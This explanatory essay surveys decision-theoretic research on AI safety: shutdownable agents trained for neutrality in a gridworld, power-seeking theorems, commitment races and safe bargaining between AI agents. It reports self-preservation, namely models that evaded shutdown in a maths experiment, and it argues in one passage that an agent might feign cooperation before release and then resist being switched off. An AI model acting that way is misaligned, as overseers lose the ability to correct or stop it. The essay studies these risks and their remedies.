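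The agent may also have no reason to preserve its gaps. If it prefers X to Y, it will resist a change that would make it choose Y. But if it has a gap between X and Y and comes to prefer X, it will just choose something it already found acceptable. Thornley has called this a serious limitation. He has considered training agents to value their own pattern of preferences, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

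### Coins and a delay button

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested part of the proposal on very simple agents. Each agent moved around a *gridworld*, a small grid of squares with walls and coins. In the main example, a run lasted four steps unless the agent entered a square with a shutdown-delay button, which added four more. The best coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

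With an ordinary reward, the agent simply earns the value of the coins it collects, so it learns to press the button and take the larger coin. To train an agent that doesn't favour either length, the researchers grouped the runs into series of 64 and used this reward for each coin:

Reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The fraction c/m removes the advantage of long runs. The current run is number i in the series, and N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length. The number of possible lengths, k, is 2. The researchers set λ to 0.9.

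Suppose three of the first four runs were long and one was short. In the fifth run, the agent's reward is multiplied by 0.9^(3 − 2) = 0.9 if it chooses a long run and by 0.9^(1 − 2) ≈ 1.11 if it chooses a short one. The multiplier is higher for whichever length has been less common. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate between the two lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time it has.

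The researchers measured the agent's usefulness and neutrality. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. *Neutrality* is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p × log₂(p), where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The researchers trained ten agents with each reward, each for 131,072 runs.

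| Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| Designed for neutrality | 0.900 | 0.9945 |

An agent that chose one length about 97% of the time would have a neutrality of 0.199, and one that split its choices about 54% to 46% would have a neutrality of 0.9945. The new reward therefore had the intended effect. It lowered usefulness by about four percentage points, and the agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as before.

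The formula requires the designer to know m, which would be difficult outside a gridworld. In a further test, the researchers left m out, set one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. At a neutrality of 0.5, an agent still chooses its less common length about 11% of the time. A rough estimate of m might therefore be good enough.

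#### From random choice to leaving the button alone

These agents pressed the delay button about half the time. The researchers didn't want them to avoid it altogether, because that would have been a preference for shorter runs. Pressing it this often seems unsafe, but they expect an advanced agent to behave differently in the real world, where its actions only change the *chances* of an early or late shutdown and resisting takes resources. They say an agent that chose lengths at random but also spent resources to resist shutdown would be like a person who lets a coin decide and then pays to bias it. Training should discourage such self-defeating behaviour.

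This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The button always worked, and no agent had to decide whether to give something up for a better chance of a longer run. A system could also learn to behave randomly where training rewards it, without acquiring a general lack of preference. The researchers say their argument is somewhat speculative, and they plan to test agents with buttons that delay shutdown only some of the time. They also want to find out whether agents built on language models refuse to give anything up to shift probability between options they don't rank.

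The agents were also far simpler than the ones the proposal is meant for. Each stored its policy in a table instead of a neural network, and the researchers have not yet measured how well neutrality carries over to gridworlds not seen in training. They hope neutrality will be easier to teach than human values because it is a simpler goal, but that too is untested.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the methods for keeping agents shutdownable greatly reduce performance. The loss in the gridworld was small, but the agents only collected coins for four or eight steps, which is little evidence of the loss in harder work. Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as serious as the literature suggests. He discusses an experiment in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. Three of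 them, all since superseded, found a way to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% or less in two of the three, but only to 72% in the other. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake, and that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in a follow-up with three leading models.

### What a model of power-seeking assumes

Tarsney asks whether we should expect an agent to seek power when we know nothing about its goals. He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. He then draws the agent's utility function at random, favouring no outcome over any other, and proves two main results.

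If one branch of a decision tree offers every lottery that another branch offers and some more besides, the agent is more likely than not to take the branch with more lotteries. If that branch's range of lotteries extends the other's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. With some idealisation, these results also cover survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could have brought about by staying alive and doing nothing.

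Many branches can't be ranked this way. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely. The other branch lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
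| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent takes the first branch, and one that is hard to please takes the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of branches by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. He thinks power-seeking is easier to predict if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would tempt most expected-utility maximisers.

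All these results assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney's agent ranks each branch by the best lottery it offers and ignores its own past choices, but an agent with preferential gaps that follows Petersen's rule takes its past choices into account. Suppose two agents of this second kind face a choice between B and A-minus. The first refuses A-minus because it gave up A to reach this choice, while the second never had A and may choose either. A fixed ranking of the branches cannot predict the behaviour of both agents.

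The survival result also fails for an agent that satisfies POST, because the agent has no general preference for longer trajectories. It could still want money or computing power to use in whatever time it has, so Thornley's gaps weaken the prediction that agents will resist shutdown much more than the prediction that they will acquire resources.

The probabilities at chance nodes in Tarsney's trees are fixed, so losing an option can never help his agent, and by Hammond's result it makes no difference whether the agent is resolute. Neither is true if someone predicts the agent's choice, as in the toxin puzzle.

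Thorstad points out that another of Thornley's theorems also depends on the choice rule. The theorem concerns an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. If six conditions hold and the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button. One of the conditions is backward induction, which is sophisticated choice. Thorstad doesn't challenge that condition, but he notes that some theorists do.

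### Job offers and the driver's fare

An agent that keeps B in the job chain and a hitchhiker who pays her driver are both keeping to a plan, but we can accept the agent's choice without accepting the hitchhiker's. When the agent refuses A-minus, it does not act against any preference, because it has no preference between A-minus and B. The hitchhiker, once in town, would rather keep the $1,000, so she has to override a preference to pay.

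One can therefore hold that an agent should never act against its present preferences, but may let its past decide between options it doesn't rank. On this view, it should refuse A-minus and she should keep her money. Petersen's rule fits this view, since it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. Anyone who thinks an agent should keep to a good plan even against its present preferences will also want it to refuse A-minus. So the view that she should pay commits someone to keeping to the plan in both cases, but the view that she should keep her money doesn't commit anyone to accepting A-minus.

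A stricter view rejects both kinds of resolute choice. It requires an agent to choose as it would if the decision tree began at the present node. Job A is no longer available, just as the rescue is already over, so neither should affect the agent's choice. The agent may then take A-minus, which makes it vulnerable to the money pump again. A defender could reply that the loss is only permitted and that an agent could avoid it by luck or foresight, but this defence is weak if the agent will face such chains thousands of times.

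Thornley thinks the philosophical objections to resolute choice matter less here, because the question is what artificial agents will do, not what rationality requires of them. A programmer could get an agent to refuse A-minus by having it store a list of the options it has turned down. It is harder to say what would make an agent pay the driver.

Suppose developers release an agent only if they predict that it will later let them switch it off. An expected-utility maximiser that wants to keep running has an incentive to seem cooperative before release. Once released, it is in the hitchhiker's position, because it already has what it wanted and can only lose by allowing the shutdown. The developers could rely on it only if it would keep to a plan against its own preferences. If Thornley's proposal works, the agent doesn't have to do this, because as long as resisting shutdown has some downside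 for it, it will still prefer not to interfere with the shutdown button when the time comes.

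## Agents that race to commit

In most of the cases so far, one party predicts and the other decides whether to commit. Two capable agents might each be able to do both. The game of *Chicken* shows how this can go wrong. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives one driver's payoffs, and the other driver's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
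|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window, a rival who sees this will swerve, because −1 is better than −10. He will also swerve if he predicts that she will do it. The driver who commits first therefore wins, but if both throw out their wheels before either learns what the other has done, they both get −10.

Suppose a driver thinks there is a probability r that her rival has already committed to going straight. If he hasn't, he will notice her commitment and swerve, so committing is worth (1 − r) × 1 − r × 10 = 1 − 11r. If she waits, she will swerve if he has committed, and both will swerve if he waits too, so waiting is worth −r. Committing is better when r is below 0.1. If each driver thinks r is 5%, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so both commit and crash.

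Both drivers calculated correctly, but their beliefs about each other were badly wrong. If each committed 10% of the time and both knew this, neither could gain by changing strategy, and they would crash in only one game in a hundred.

### Why "first" does not refer to the clock

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that advanced AI systems could get caught in *commitment races*. His argument is about agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how they came to face a choice. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to credible threats itself. It therefore gains a great deal by committing before its rivals do.

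"Before" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other. Suppose developers finish one agent in January and another in June. In January the first agent works out that the second will commit to going straight whatever anyone else does, so it plans to swerve. The second agent wins even though it didn't exist when the first made its plan. If the first agent had committed to going straight without thinking about the second, the second might have discovered this in June and swerved.

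An agent can therefore lose its advantage by thinking about a rival. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will also want to avoid foolish commitments, but he worries that the pressure to be first will make them commit much sooner than they otherwise should.

Even well-meant commitments could conflict. In one of his examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose, for instance, that they are dividing $100 and the second system has no use for more than $50. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is about $67 for the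 first and $33 for the second. If the first system insists on $67 and the second on $50, each will think the other is demanding too much and punish it.

One objection is that people rarely ruin themselves this way. Kokotajlo replies that software can make more extreme commitments than people can, because it can change its own code, and that its commitments may be easier to prove. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against or have little reputation to lose. These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but the argument is informal, and Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

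The ability to commit also has benefits. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it as a natural way for agents to cooperate when they have little reason to trust each other. But a commitment may be credible only if no human can cancel it. This gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents, and without the ability to cancel, they lose a safeguard against commitments made by mistake.

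### Two updateless agents

An updateless agent never needs to bind itself, which helps it against a predictor who simply responds to its policy. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin analysed a game of Chicken in which a perfect predictor moves first and an agent, Alice, sees the move before making her own. If Alice would swerve on seeing the predictor go straight, he goes straight and she gets −1. If she would go straight regardless, he swerves and she gets 1. An updateless Alice therefore plans to go straight whatever she sees.

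Suppose the predictor is updateless too. Each agent wants to be the one that ignores the other's commitment, so each has to choose a policy using only its prior beliefs about the other. If each has enough prior confidence that the other will swerve, both go straight. An agent that updated on its rival's commitment would have swerved and lost only 1. So updatelessness doesn't end the race, and it can make the outcome worse, because adopting it amounts to making many commitments at once.

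The agents would be safe if they were exact copies and knew it. Each could then reason that going straight gives both −10 and swerving gives both 0, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. But systems from different developers, with different priors, may not be similar enough for one system's choice to determine the other's.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because its policy already specifies the best response to anything it might learn. This is true of observations, but a real agent also has to think in order to choose its policy, and while thinking it may work out what its rival will do. It may then give way if it uses that conclusion, or crash into a rival it could have predicted if it doesn't. The same difficulty arose with the digit of pi, where it was unclear how much the agent's prior should include, and nobody has found a general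 solution.

### Threats from stubborn blackmailers

Refusing to give in to threats works best against a blackmailer who checks first whether her victim will pay. In the mechanical blackmail case, an FDT agent refuses because a blackmailer who predicts the refusal won't start her program. But she could commit to starting it whatever she predicts. If the victim learns of that commitment before choosing its own policy, paying looks cheaper than refusing. If the victim has already committed to refusing and she knows it, making her own commitment would cost her $1,000,000 for no gain.

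Nobody can profit from threatening an agent that never gives in, but a blackmailer can still ruin it if she expected it to give in and committed to her threat too early. As with mistaken blackmailers, even an updateless victim should pay if these stubborn blackmailers target more than 0.1% of those who would refuse.

### Rewarding fair policies

A commitment can depend on what the other side commits to. Such a commitment can solve the prisoner's dilemma, in which an unconditional promise to cooperate lets the other player defect and earn more. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that mutual cooperation can become stable if each player commits to cooperate on condition that the other does too. In an example from 1984, a program reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if that code is identical to its own. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate,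 and neither can gain by submitting a different one. This result is proven and holds even for causal agents, because each program's code affects what the other does.

Chicken is harder because the players disagree about which good outcome to aim for. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting, which takes place only if both choose the same slot.

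| Slot both choose | First principal | Second principal |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each side expects the other to submit a program that proposes its own side's favourite slot but accepts a different one if the opposing program will propose only that slot. Each side then does best by submitting a program that proposes only its own favourite. The two favourites differ, so no meeting takes place and both sides get 0. Both sides could have written conditional commitments, but their beliefs about each other gave them no reason to.

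Yudkowsky has suggested discouraging unfair demands by sometimes refusing them. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 and one of them considers $5 each fair. If the other demands $6, the first accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The agent demanding $6 then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it has no reason to demand more than $5. Always refusing would also deter the demand, but if the demand came anyway, both agents would get nothing every time instead of about one time in six.

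The main objection is that the rule deters only agents that learn of it before settling their own demands. An agent that has already committed to $6, or that sincerely believes $6 is fair, will keep demanding it. It may even have its own rule for punishing agents whose idea of fairness is too different from its own. The rule reduces what agents lose in a clash, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree on what is fair.

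### Commitments open to revision

Macé, Clifton and Kollin try to make early commitments less dangerous by letting agents reconsider when they think of a new possibility. Suppose Alice commits to going straight against the predictor without ever having imagined a "crazy" predictor who goes straight no matter what. When she sees him go straight, the possibility occurs to her. An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then switches to the policy that would have been best with that prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that some probabilities may change without the agent fully updating on the evidence.

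Let p be the prior probability that Alice now thinks she should have assigned to the crazy predictor. With the payoffs in the table above, a policy of going straight is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p, and a policy of swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1. She should swerve if p is above 2/11 (about 18%). Macé and colleagues use slightly different payoffs, which put the cut-off at 10%. If Alice thinks both kinds of predictor were equally likely, keeping her commitment is worth −4.5, so she swerves.

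But a normal predictor can foresee this and go straight to make Alice think of the crazy predictor, so that she swerves. She could prevent this trick by refusing to reconsider, but then she would crash whenever the predictor really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first property, which seems right here, since Alice would otherwise have to ignore a danger she now takes seriously.

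They leave open whether an open-minded agent would want to stay open-minded. Other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment and bring back the pressure to stop thinking early. Open-mindedness also doesn't help two agents who have already thought of every relevant possibility but are each too confident that the other will back down.

### Making conflict cheaper

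Another approach reduces the damage from the agents' disagreement without resolving it. Two drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 0. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that neither will agree if both expect to win. The drivers who each expected 0.45 from committing would refuse the coin toss.

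Making the crash less harmful can leave both drivers worse off. Suppose a crash gives each driver a payoff of −2 instead of −10. Going straight is then better than swerving if the rival goes straight less than half the time, up from a tenth. If both drivers go straight half the time, they crash in a quarter of their games and average −0.5 each. In the original game, with each going straight a tenth of the time, they average −0.1.

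A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this by making every outcome at least as good for everyone while preserving the players' incentives. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, the second player has an extra option, "concede", which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose it, because swerving is always better. Before playing, the two agree to write "go straight" or "swerve" on paper and to let the result determine what they actually do.

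| Written choices (first, second) | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Straight, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The second row results when the second player concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8 points. The top row results when they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

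The agreement changes each payoff v to v/2 + 2.5, which halves the gaps between payoffs. With or without it, going straight is best if the rival does so less than a sixth of the time. Each player can therefore keep the same strategy and the same confidence of winning, and still be better off under the agreement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove conditions under which such agreements exist. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract tied to the game's result, such an agreement exists in nearly every game in which their total payoff isn't fixed. But they assume that players will play two games with the same structure in the same way. The players must also be able to make a joint, binding agreement before either commits separately, and agents in a race may fail to do this. Even if they can, they may disagree about which improvement to adopt.

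DiGiovanni and his co-authors partly solve this last problem for programs that read each other's code. Each program contains a default strategy and a list of acceptable alternatives, which can depend on the other program's list. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful result, the programs look for an alternative on both lists. This way, the assistants that insisted on different slots could settle on slot 3 and get 1 each instead of 0.

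An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players lose nothing by using programs that guarantee each player at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the Chicken game at the start of this section, that payoff is −1, so two programs that would otherwise crash would lose at most 1 each instead of 10. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that this approach can't always guarantee more.

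The proof assumes that a player who adds these fallback options doesn't expect the other to respond by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this is plausible because the options give the other side no more than its worst efficient payoff. One could still object that a rival who knows it will lose 1 instead of 10 in a clash has less reason to avoid one. The theorem applies to players with particular beliefs and doesn't establish whether real agents would hold them.

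#### Redirecting a threat

A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent leaves a local market. Bob can make his agent as averse to Alice burning $100 as it is to the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed. Alice loses nothing by switching, whereas she would have less to gain if Bob's agent committed never to give in.

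*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. It used 101 scenarios and several older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Further training worked much better, as did a three-step method in which a model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. The fresh conversation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if the conversation shows that the threat is harmless.

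The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In situations without threats where a model could stop money from being burned, it changed the model's choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for further training. These results show that a developer can give a model the required behaviour in simple cases where it can only give in or refuse, but no real opponent had to decide which threat to make. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, Alice must also believe that the agent cares equally about both threats, and even then she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this might harm him if she didn't notice.

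### How much the agents must see

A commitment can make a rival swerve only if the rival detects it. Suppose a rival swerves if he detects the agent's commitment, which has probability t, and goes straight if he doesn't. Committing then has an expected payoff of t × 1 − (1 − t) × 10 = 11t − 10 for the agent, and swerving has a payoff of −1, so committing is better only when t is above 9/11, or about 82%. If the rival is likely to swerve anyway, a much lower probability of detection is enough. Agents are therefore most tempted to race when they expect rivals to notice their commitments or to swerve regardless.

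Most of the remedies require more transparency than the race does. An agent can win at Chicken just by convincing its rival that it will go straight. DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs have to read each other's code exactly and check that it follows an agreed template, and the proofs don't cover agents that can do this only roughly. Today's neural networks can't be read that exactly. Partial transparency could therefore be worse than none if it lets agents recognise threats but not offers to renegotiate.

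Outside enforcement could partly replace inspecting code, since two companies can sign a contract without reading each other's software. If a fallback makes conflict less damaging, a rival may raise its demands in response, and it is harder to confirm that it hasn't. Even a complete copy of the rival's code might not show this, because the programmers may have raised the demands before they wrote the code.
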